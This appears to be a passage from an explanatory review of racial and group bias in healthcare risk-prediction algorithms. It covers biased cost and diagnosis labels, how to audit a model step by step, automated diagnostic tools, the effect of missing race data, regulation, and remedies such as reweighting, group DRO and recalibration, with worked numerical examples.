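Obermeyer has continued to support using algorithms to find patients who need help early, but he said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that many of the algorithms used for this have the bias his team described. He revisited the industry's progress in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), where the discussion stressed that the context around the data determines how useful and fair a model is.

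Cost labels remain in use. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Medicaid outreach programmes typically rely on models that predict high costs. UC Davis and the Veterans Health Administration show that large health systems can use other labels, but there is no count of how many have switched.

Cost is also the standard label for setting payments. Medicare adjusts what it pays for each person using a score that predicts spending. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicare covers more than 65 million Americans, and proposes replacing the score with a machine-learning model that also predicts one-year cost.

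That is easier to defend than using cost to choose patients, since a payment is supposed to cover the cost of care. But past spending may be less than a group needed. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that formulas based on past spending can perpetuate disparities in the private Medicare plans that now cover more than half of beneficiaries. In the earlier example, a health system spends $2,000 per condition on group A and $1,600 on group B. If group A has 90% of the conditions, a formula that ignores group pays $1,960 per condition. For each of group B's conditions, an insurer keeps $360 if it leaves their care unchanged and loses $40 if it raises their care to group A's level.

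### Whether patients' health changed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from applying a model to old records, which can show whom the model would have flagged but not whom staff would then have called, who would have accepted help, or whether anyone would have been healthier as a result. UC Davis trained its outreach staff and had them call at different times of the month to reach more people, but the published audit evaluates the model's predictions, not enrolment or later health.

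A successful programme can make a model that is already in use look inaccurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups and correctly predicts that each patient has a 30% risk of a hospital stay without help. If a programme reaches only group A and prevents a third of its stays, there will be 20 stays in group A and 30 in group B. An auditor would then conclude that the model overestimated group A's risk. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for readmissions. Black patients were more likely to attend major teaching hospitals, which may be better at preventing readmissions, and this could explain some of the false positives among Black patients.

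Audit results also go out of date. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one version of the CAN score to veterans' records from several years. Among those in the top tenth of risk, the share who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020. Among all veterans, it fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The label counts someone who avoided hospital in 2020 as healthier than a similar patient in 2016, even though they may not have been. Apart from the UC Davis study, the audits of hospital use and cost described above used data from before the Covid-19 pandemic.

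Three studies in the federal review compared patients before and after an algorithm was introduced, and none found a wider disparity. With a scoring system for chest pain, more people went home early, and there was no detectable racial difference in later heart attacks and deaths among low-risk patients. A new kidney allocation system, which included ethnicity to address existing disparities, narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in joining the waiting list.

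The lung transplant study came closest to measuring health. Before the United States began ranking candidates by a lung allocation score, 43.8% of Black and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. The study had no comparison group under the old rules, so other changes in care over the same years may explain part of the improvement.

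## How to find the cause of a disparity

Most of the audits above compared a model's predictions with the label it was trained to predict, so they could find a gap between groups but rarely its cause. If the label is biased, a model that disadvantages a group can pass such an audit, and a model can fail even though it treats equally ill people alike.

### Why a biased label misleads an auditor

In the earlier spending example ($2,000 a year per chronic condition in group A and $1,600 in group B), suppose the groups are equally large and equally ill. A cost model whose inputs don't distinguish the groups predicts $1,800 per condition for everyone, while a model that includes each patient's group as an input predicts every cost exactly. The table shows patients with five conditions.

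| Model | Predicted cost, A | Actual cost, A | Predicted cost, B | Actual cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without group | $9,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| With group | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

An auditor who compares predictions only with actual costs will fault the model that omits group membership and approve the one that includes it. The auditor will not see that adding group membership gives equally ill patients different scores depending on their group, whereas the model without it scores them equally.

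Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, state the problem formally. Let Y be the target of interest and S the best possible prediction of the label from a person's features and group. The label is biased if, at some score s,

average Y in group A when S = s ≠ average Y in group B when S = s

In the example, a score of $8,000 corresponds to four conditions in group A and five in group B. Since S is the best possible prediction of the label, neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove the difference.

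Mhasawade and colleagues found the same pattern in the synthetic version of the 2019 audit data. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. Among patients at the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the inputs made the costs equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

Of the 63 fairness measures that Matos and colleagues reviewed, 15 ignore the label and use only the model's output, such as the share of each group that it flags. In the earlier kidney disease example, the model flagged 20% of group A and 10% of group B, which would have alerted an auditor. However, the same difference would appear if group B really had half as much disease, so these measures cannot establish the cause of a disparity on their own.

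### An audit step by step

In their 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues call a model biased if people with the same score have different needs depending on their race or another sensitive attribute. They advise organisations to start by listing every algorithm in use, including simple point scores, which staff may not think of as algorithms. Searching the health record for field names that contain words such as "score", "risk" or "predict" can find more.

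For each model, the auditor then writes down what it predicts and what it ought to predict. This can take some research. In the playbook's worked example, a team calls its tool a "risk engine" but cannot say which variable it predicts, and only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts next year's cost. The auditor identifies what the tool ought to predict, the target of interest, by asking what decision it informs. The team uses it to offer extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse. No automated check can identify the target of interest, because it is often missing from the data.

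The next task is to find a second measure of the target that does not depend on whatever may have distorted the label.

| Label | What may distort it | Possible second measure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cost | Access to care and how much is spent on each group | Blood pressure, blood sugar | Covers only patients who had the test |
| Diagnosis | Doctors' choices about whom to test | A survey that gives everyone the same test | Often too small, or covers different patients |
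| Hospital admission | Where people go for care | Deaths | Many deaths have other causes |

Mhasawade and colleagues show how much such a measure can prove. If it depends only on the target and random error, then a gap between groups at equal scores means there is also a gap in the target. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because random error can hide one. For a yes-or-no measure that is equally accurate in both groups,

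measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the measure identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. If both are 80%, a true gap of 20 percentage points is measured as 12 points.

After finding a second measure, the auditor sorts patients into narrow score bands and compares the groups within each band on both the label and the second measure. The bands near the threshold matter most because an error there changes who gets help, and an average over all bands can hide a large error in them.

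| Gap in the label at equal scores | Gap in the second measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The label is biased and the model reproduces the bias |
| Yes | Yes, in the same direction | The model predicts badly for one group; the label may be biased too |
| Yes | Yes, in the opposite direction | The label is biased and the model reproduces part of the bias |
| Yes | None | The label is biased but the model does not reproduce the bias |
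| None | None | No disparity that these measures can detect |

The example's cost model that leaves out group belongs in the fourth row, and an auditor who tried to correct it would do harm. The race-blind model that Mhasawade and colleagues trained belongs in the third row.

The last step is to retrain the model with one change at a time, test each version on the same patients, and see which change affects the gap in the second measure.

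| Change | What it suggests if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Use a different label with the same inputs | The old label was part of the cause |
| Add records from the group in stages | The group had too few records |
| Add a new test or fill in missing histories | The inputs said too little about the group's risk |
| Add group membership | The group needs a different rule, or its inputs are less reliable |

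If adding group membership widens the gap, the label is probably biased. Varying the label first makes sense because extra records with the same faulty labels can reinforce the wrong rule. The causes can also mask one another. For example, if a group has both few records and poor labels, adding records might do nothing until someone corrects the labels. An auditor who has tried each change alone should therefore try them in combination before ruling out any cause.

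### Tools that offer a diagnosis

Several research groups have tried to automate parts of this work using only a dataset's features, labels and groups. As with underdiagnosis, features and labels alone cannot show whether a label is faulty, so the tools must rely on indirect signs.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that estimates how hard each group's records are to learn. It takes the records of people from one group who share a label, such as high cost, and uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity repeats this with samples of different sizes to produce a learning curve, then calculates a score from the curve's shape. Each additional point doubles the estimated number of records needed.

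If two groups with the same label have different scores, Gulamali and colleagues suspect the label and prefer whichever label gives the smallest difference. They also calculate a score for the groups combined. If combining the groups raises the score, they recommend concentrating on the group that is harder to learn. Otherwise, they recommend collecting balanced data.

A test of AEquity on the health-cost problem used 1,024 patients, balanced by race. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), meaning one group needed about 39% more records than the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). The test therefore supported the same label as the 2019 audit, with a small fraction of the patients. Among low-risk patients, the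 groups differed on every label, though least on active conditions.

This result is useful, but the researchers already knew which label was better. The score measures whether patients with the same label have similar records, not their need. Two equally ill groups could get different scores if they had different diseases. And the score would hardly change if doctors missed a random half of one group's cases, because the diagnosed patients would still resemble the undiagnosed ones.

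In another test, on data from a US health survey, Gulamali and colleagues chose death within five years as a less biased label than death within one year, because the scores of Black and White people differed by 0.60 with the five-year label and by 1.00 with the one-year label. But there is little reason to think that survey staff record early deaths less reliably than later ones. The larger difference with the one-year label more likely reflects who dies early and from what.

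The advice on collecting data is also hard to follow in this case. For five-year mortality, the score was 7.0 for White people, 6.6 for Black people and 7.0 for the two groups combined. Under the published procedure, the group with the higher score has priority, yet the researchers prioritised data from Black people. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify underlying causes, such as poor access to care, when the data contain no information about them.

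Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit procedure and deliberately tested it until it failed. They generated synthetic patients for 16 diseases, so they knew the cause of every disparity. The part that diagnoses causes uses two probes:

- The proxy probe replaces the disadvantaged group's values in chosen proxy features with values typical of a reference group, and records how far the predictions move.
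- The disagreement probe measures whether predictions and labels differ more in that group than in everyone else.

The procedure compares both results with those from a matched dataset that has no added disparity. It then returns one of three conclusions: the model relies on misleading proxies, the labels are noisy, or there is no material disparity.

| Situation | Misleading proxies | Noisy labels | No material disparity |
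|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes present | 21 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Misleading proxies present, but the probe tests the wrong features | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

When there was at most one cause and the probe had the right features, all 144 verdicts were correct. When both causes were present, every verdict identified only one of them. When the probe tested the wrong features, it missed the disparity in three-quarters of cases and attributed it to the labels in the rest, without any warning of an error. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the proxy features before the audit, justifying the choice and reporting it with the verdict.

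Applying this to a real hospital would be even harder, because there is no matched set of real patients without the disparity to compare against. The disagreement probe also reveals label errors that a model fails to learn, but the most harmful errors are often ones it learns well. The probe would probably miss the bias in a label like health cost, for example, because the model in the 2019 audit predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

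Ceccon and colleagues take a more modest approach with what they call a Data Bias Profile, which describes a dataset with three numbers instead of giving a verdict. The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. Group separability is the measure described earlier, and the separation difference is meant to detect label bias:

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC_A − AUC_B) + (AUC_AB − AUC_BA)]

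AUC_A and AUC_B are the AUCs within the advantaged group A and the disadvantaged group B. AUC_AB is the cross-group AUC for positive cases from A and negative cases from B, and AUC_BA is the one for positive cases from B and negative cases from A. If the four values are 0.85, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.70, the separation difference is ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15.

When the researchers added faults to their datasets, each number generally rose with the fault it was meant to detect, although the separation difference barely changed on the COMPAS data. The separation difference can also miss severe label bias. The model in the kidney disease example reproduced each group's diagnoses exactly, so all four AUCs would be 1 and the separation difference would be 0, even though half of group B's cases were missing.

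Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile cannot always distinguish faulty data from real differences between groups, and they give no thresholds for what counts as too much bias. The profile may be most useful for deciding where to look. For example, high group separability means that any label bias would fall mostly on the affected group, which makes finding a second measure more urgent.

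### Missing race data, small groups and closed models

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 US primary care practices, all of whom eventually had a race or ethnicity on record. For over 73% of them, this information was recorded late, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. The study left out about 900,000 people whose race was never recorded or was unreadable, so the full problem is larger.

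Delays in recording patients' race distort comparisons because the patients affected are older, sicker and visit more often. Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed what an analyst would have seen just after the first quarter of 2018, when 41% of that quarter's patients had no race on record. The analyst's estimate of the share of Hispanic patients who had a blood-sugar test would have been 5.6 percentage points too low. Errors in the gaps between groups were smaller, averaging 1.3 points for this test, because most groups' rates were too low by similar amounts.

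Local figures were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. Guessing race from names and addresses, a common remedy, did not significantly reduce the errors across all the health outcomes. An audit of last year's patients may therefore be more reliable than one of last month's, although it will be slower to reveal a new fault.

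Small groups cause a different problem. The smallest gap in false negative rates that an audit can reliably detect depends on how many people in each group have the outcome, which is often a small share of the group. Roy and colleagues use this approximation, where n is that number in the smaller group:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

With nine people who have the outcome, the smallest detectable gap is about 60 percentage points. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,300 people with the outcome in each group, or 13,000 patients per group if a tenth of them have it. These figures assume a rate of about 30% and an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

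In the synthetic data, error rates differed by 11 points between age groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The test could only have detected gaps of 33 points or more. Reporting that minimum beside each result would stop readers from concluding that there is no disparity when the sample was too small to detect one.

Larger categories give more reliable estimates but can hide how badly a model serves some of the people in them. If a category contains two equally large subgroups, and a model overestimates risk by five points in one and underestimates it by five in the other, the category as a whole will look perfectly calibrated. Gosciak and colleagues combined Asian patients with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders when estimating rates of illness, although race data had arrived faster for one group than for the other.

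Splitting patients by two characteristics at once reveals more but quickly leaves too little data in each group. Roy and colleagues found the largest gaps in the synthetic patients when they combined race with insurance, but the smallest of the resulting groups had an average of three people with the outcome, and they reported the gaps without testing them. A practical compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, on clinical grounds, and pool several years of records for them.

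A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial model it has bought, but it can still complete most of the audit, because comparing groups at equal scores requires only the scores and the hospital's own records. For the final step, it can train its own simple models on different labels, as the 2019 team did. This would show whether the choice of label matters for its patients, but not exactly what is wrong with the commercial model.

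### Who has to look

Developers know how a model works, but hospitals have the records of patients' later health that can show whether the model measures the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that each organisation make one senior executive responsible for its algorithms, supported by a committee that includes people from the affected groups. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health-system leaders have the most direct leverage because they decide which tools to buy. The article includes a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

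The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 also requires them to state what their data are supposed to measure, which is close to naming the target of interest. It allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify how to examine data for bias. A developer could count the records from each group and still miss a biased label.

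The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current text of the Act gives the dates that now apply.

A 2024 US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibited healthcare organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A search for tools that use race as an input would miss the cost model in the 2019 audit, which did not, although the general prohibition could still apply to it.

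Another federal rule from 2024 required makers of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive tools they supply, including how the developers had assessed fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement. In November 2026 Runquist described federal requirements as narrowing, which makes it more important for hospitals to secure information and audit rights in their contracts.

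Rules on race data are also patchy. Gosciak and colleagues found no widespread US requirement for healthcare organisations to record race promptly and in a standard form. When they wrote, a federal regulation was due to require states to report core health-quality measures by race, starting in 2027, and California had begun to require annual equity reports from hospitals. These reports cover patients' care rather than the models that help allocate it, but they could give auditors more of the data they need.

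## Ways to reduce the disparity and what they cost

A remedy that works for one cause of a disparity can do nothing about another, or make it worse.

| Remedy | Fault it can fix | Result if the fault lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a closer label or combine several | The label measures the wrong thing | A group with few records still gets unstable predictions |
| Model the recording errors | Doctors miss cases at known rates that differ by group | The model overstates risk in a group that really has less disease |
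| Collect more records | The group has few records | The model reproduces a wrong label more reliably |
| Reweight records or train for the worst-served group | The model mainly fits the majority's pattern | Wrong labels can gain influence |
| Recalibrate each group's scores | Scores are too high or too low for a group, and the label is sound | Scores move closer to the biased label |
| Set a threshold for each group | Scores understate one group's need by a known amount | Some people miss care that would help them, and others get care that would not |

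### Choosing or combining labels

The most direct remedy for a poor label is to replace it with a better one. In the 2019 audit, replacing cost with an index of health and cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same risk score by 84%. A model trained on the new label predicts the old outcome less accurately, which matters only if someone still needs that prediction.

Combining labels helps when one overstates a group's need and another understates it. If cost understates group B's need by 20% and emergency visits overstate it by 20%, an index that weights the two equally will be about right for the group. But if the second label is a count of recorded conditions that also understates need by 20%, the index will be as biased as cost alone. Someone also has to decide how much an emergency visit should count compared with a chronic condition, because that can't be determined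 from data.

### Correcting for missed diagnoses

If no better label exists, analysts can model how the recording goes wrong. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, start with two rates for each group: the share of true cases that go unrecorded, and the share of healthy people whom the records wrongly label as cases. Training then has four steps:

1. The model estimates a person's true risk, p.
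2. A fixed formula converts p into the chance of a positive record: p × (1 − missed share) + (1 − p) × false-positive share.
3. Training compares this figure with the recorded label and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
4. After training, the user drops the formula and takes p as the score.

In the earlier kidney disease example, doctors diagnosed 10% of group B but missed half of its cases. The trained model estimates the group's true risk at 20%, because 20% × 0.5 = 10%. The formula requires each person's group during training, but the finished model does not have to use group as an input.

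The assumed rates can't be checked from the records alone, because a true risk of 20% with half of cases missed fits the data exactly as well as 10% with none missed, or 40% with three-quarters missed. If doctors had missed nobody, the correction would wrongly double group B's estimated risk. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the rates from outside knowledge or from a small sample that has both the biased and the correct label.

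The label correction above also assumes that doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk within a group, although they usually find advanced disease more easily. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) relax this assumption. In their model, a person's features predict an unobserved severity, and the person has diabetes if severity passes one threshold. Doctors diagnose it only if severity passes a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance. The model assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis.

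Leaving out a small random term for individual differences, the link between the two risks is

log-odds of diagnosis = log-odds of disease − shift

where the log-odds of a risk r is the logarithm of r/(1 − r). Published research put the share of people with diabetes who had no diagnosis at 16% among the insured and 29% among the uninsured. With 14% of people having diabetes, these figures imply shifts of about 0.21 and 0.38. If a model trained on diagnoses gives two people a risk of 20%, the corrected risk is 23.6% for the insured person and 26.8% for the uninsured one. Among uninsured people, the model implies that doctors miss 31% of cases when the true risk is 5%, but only 16% when it is 60%.

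The researchers tested this on a US health survey that included blood tests, which they held back from training. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and including insurance status worsened the underestimate for uninsured people. The corrected model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the blood-test labels, so most of the gain was in calibration.

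This was a favourable test because good estimates of underdiagnosis existed for the same country and nearly the same years. Without such estimates, the correction can fail. In a simulation, Mikhaeil and colleagues entered a wrong value for the relationship between neighbourhood policing and crime, and errors linked to neighbourhood returned. Their approach is Bayesian, so analysts can enter a range of plausible values instead of one and see how much the predictions change. A large change may mean the label is too poor to use.

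### Changing how much each record counts

Reweighting makes some records count more in the average error. In the earlier cut-off example, the best cut-off was 5 for 90% of patients and 7 for the other 10%. Giving each record from the small group nine times the weight moves the shared cut-off from 5.2 to 6. But the weights add no information, and with 900 records from one group and 100 from the other, an average weighted this way is only about as precise as an average of 360 equally weighted records.

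Collecting new records avoids this loss. Gulamali and colleagues used their learning-curve score to decide which patients' chest X-rays to add to the training data, and this narrowed racial gaps in AUC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

Weights can also compensate for missed diagnoses. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that two groups truly have the same rate of disease, p, and that doctors miss a share f of cases in group B. Each positive record in group B then gets the weight

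weight = [1 − p × (1 − f)] / [(1 − f) × (1 − p)]

In the kidney disease example, p is 20% and f is 50%, so the weight is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Group B's 100 diagnosed patients count as 225 against 900 others, the same ratio as group A's 200 to 800. If group B really had half as much disease as group A, this weight would make the model overestimate group B's risk.

This method can fail when records are also missing. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom 200 are ill. The data include all the ill people but only 200 of the 600 healthy ones, and doctors have missed half of the cases. The records then show 100 cases among 400 people, or 25%, which is the same as the true rate. The formula for the weights therefore makes no correction, although half of the ill people are labelled healthy.

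Even when no records are missing, the evidence on reweighting is mixed. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined earlier simulations and found that a similar method corrected for a skewed selection of records but not for label bias. One likely reason is that reweighting leaves the wrong labels in the data.

### Training for the worst-served group

Choosing weights in advance requires a guess about which group needs help. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights respond to each group's error during training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average error with a different objective:

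choose the model f that minimises the largest value, over all groups g, of (mean error in g)

Each group starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. One pass of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a training record and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of that record's group by e^(step size × loss).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that record, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

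Suppose groups A and B both have a weight of 0.5, the step size is 1, and the record comes from group B with a loss of 0.8. Group B's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.11. After rescaling, the weights are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. Over many passes, groups with high losses gain influence.

In the cut-off example, this objective selects a cut-off of 6, which makes the two groups' losses equal but raises the average.

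The trade-off was smaller in the three tasks that Sagawa and colleagues tested. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The second was recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare, and the third was judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
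|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These gains required limits on how closely the model could fit the training data. A large neural network can memorise its training records, which brings every group's training error close to zero and leaves almost no difference between groups for group DRO's weights to correct. With standard settings on the hair-colour task, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO scored higher only when the researchers stopped training early or penalised large parameters.

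A group's error can also be high because its labels are wrong. Suppose some patients in both groups have a true risk of 90%, but doctors miss half of group B's cases, so its recorded risk is 45%. Group B makes up 10% of these patients, and the model must give them all the same score. Under squared loss, ordinary training gives a score of 85.5%, which is close to the true risk. Group DRO gives 50%, where the two groups' measured losses are equal, and so moves everyone towards the wrong labels. When a disease is rare, missed cases can instead make a group look easier to predict, which lowers its weight in group DRO.

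*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that many methods for reducing the disparity, especially those guided by losses or errors, can perform much worse when labels are wrong, even if each record's group is known. The paper proposes giving more weight to training records that resemble a small reference set with correct labels and known groups. This method held up better against wrong labels, including when they were concentrated in minority groups.

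Some related methods tolerate label noise well. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), giving more weight to high-loss images still helped when 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, but the errors were random rather than concentrated in one group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used a carefully labelled reference set to choose the weights, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong. This result suggests spending a limited labelling budget on a small set of reliable labels. For health need, though, someone would first have to measure need properly in the patients in the reference set.

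Group DRO remains a standard point of comparison. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on small image datasets with very few examples from minority groups. It improved results on most of them, but methods that use explanations of a model's predictions generally did better. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training record, and they could not reliably choose its settings with so few minority examples. They note that in some earlier comparisons, ordinary training matched or beat specialised methods.

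### Recalibrating scores

A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still adjust its scores. Group-wise recalibration compares past scores with outcomes in each group, then fits a correction such as

new log-odds = a_g + b_g × old log-odds

where a_g shifts the scores of group g and b_g stretches or compresses them. If b_g is positive, the ranking within the group stays the same. This is cheap, but it needs enough outcomes in each group and requires the hospital to use group membership when it scores patients.

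With a biased label, recalibration can make the predictions worse. Suppose a model gives everyone in the kidney disease example a risk of 15%, halfway between the recorded rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The true rate is 20% in both. Recalibration raises group A's scores to 20%, which is correct, but lowers group B's to 10%, so they go from five points too low to ten points too low. An audit against the records would still show perfect calibration.

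Recalibration may also have little to correct, because ordinary training already produces calibration within groups in many settings, as Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*. If the label is biased, the model is calibrated to the biased label.

Multicalibration extends calibration to many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 70 and women over 70 with diabetes. An algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where predictions differ from outcomes, then adjusts those scores. For example, if people in a group with scores near 10% have the outcome 14% of the time, it raises their scores by four percentage points. It repeats the search until no large differences remain. This can reveal errors that cancel out in a broad category. The method still needs enough records from small groups to distinguish real errors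 from chance, and it inherits any bias in the outcome it uses.

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes who receives care without changing the scores. If doctors miss half of group B's cases at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% in group B corresponds to the same true risk as a predicted 20% in group A, so group B's threshold should be half of group A's. This works only if the share of missed cases is known. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using a protected characteristic to correct predictions may conflict with US legal rules against treating people differently because of it. Separate thresholds raise the same concern.

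### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off, because adding a fairness condition cannot improve a model's fit to its training label. But if the label is wrong, a better model can look less accurate, as in the kidney disease example.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether fairer models are less accurate when the labels are biased. They sampled the COMPAS data so that both groups had the same reoffending rate, treated the original labels as correct, and then added errors that disadvantaged one group. They measured fairness by whether the model selected equal shares of each group. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the original ones.

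When the groups' true rates differed, however, enforcing equal selection reduced accuracy even against the original labels, unless the added label bias was so large that correcting it outweighed the loss. When the training sample was skewed and had few positive examples from the disadvantaged group, two methods that enforced equality on the training data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A third method avoided this by enforcing equality on unlabelled people who had not gone through the same selection.

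Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal false negative rates across groups, a constraint known as equal opportunity, can recover the best possible model from biased data. Suppose doctors miss a random half of the cases in group B. The diagnosed half are a fair sample of everyone in the group who is ill, so a model that flags 80% of them also flags about 80% of all ill patients in the group, and the measured false negative rate is still correct. But the measured false positive rate is too high, because undiagnosed patients whom the model flags count as false alarms. Equalised odds, which requires both rates to match across groups, therefore fails under label bias.

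The proof assumes unlimited data, the same true rate of disease in both groups, and a best rule that is wrong equally often in each. Group A must also be large enough. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong for fewer than a third of people, the constraint works as long as some of group B's cases are labelled correctly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model is itself fair and robust.

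The assumption that doctors miss cases at random matters most in practice. If the features reveal which ill people went undiagnosed, a model can reproduce the diagnoses exactly. Its false negative rate, measured against those diagnoses, is then zero in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity while missing half of the ill people in group B.

Some trade-offs remain even when every label is correct. Group DRO reduced average accuracy on the bird photographs by 3.5 points, and a shared cut-off cannot suit two groups that need different ones. Liu and colleagues proved that when groups differ, a score violates equal error rates and equal average scores more as it approaches the best possible prediction. Equalising the rates then means less accurate predictions for some people.

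### Closing a gap by making everyone worse off

If a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, lowering both to 75% removes the gap. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many fairness methods for image models do something similar. On celebrity photographs, stronger penalties for unequal true-positive rates narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy in every group, including the one that already had the worst results.

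They explain this by splitting error into noise, bias and variance. A large image model fits its training data almost perfectly, so both groups' error rates there are already about zero. The gap on new images comes mostly from variance, and requiring equal error rates on the training data does not reduce variance. Adding noise to the training process can still narrow the gap, because a model that guesses at random treats both groups equally.

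In the study by Zietlow and colleagues, the only method that improved results for the disadvantaged groups generated extra, varied images for whichever group was doing worst. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group, because the gap between groups can shrink while accuracy falls for everyone.

### Judging a model by patient benefit

Equalising error rates can also cause harm when the predictions are accurate. In the lung screening data that Coots and colleagues analysed, the 2% threshold missed a much larger share of cancers in Hispanic people than in Black people. Equalising false negative rates at about 15% would require thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic people, 1.3% for Asian people, 2.1% for White people and 2.3% for Black people.

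Expected benefit and harm balance at a risk of 2%. If a scan always does the same harm and finding a cancer always brings the same benefit, then

net benefit of a scan ÷ harm of a scan = (risk ÷ 2%) − 1

The new thresholds equalise the error rates but make some members of both groups worse off. A Hispanic person with a 1.1% risk would have a scan that is expected to do more harm than good, with a net benefit of −0.45. A Black person with a 2.2% risk would lose a scan with a net benefit of 0.1. Equalising screening rates would do more harm, because Black people would need a risk of about 2.6% to qualify.

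Coots and colleagues therefore argue for judging a model by how much its decisions benefit patients. Their argument depends on accurate risk estimates. If the model underestimates Hispanic people's risk, a lower threshold might be right for them, although correcting the estimates would be better. The argument also needs adapting for programmes with few places, where giving one person a place means denying it to another.

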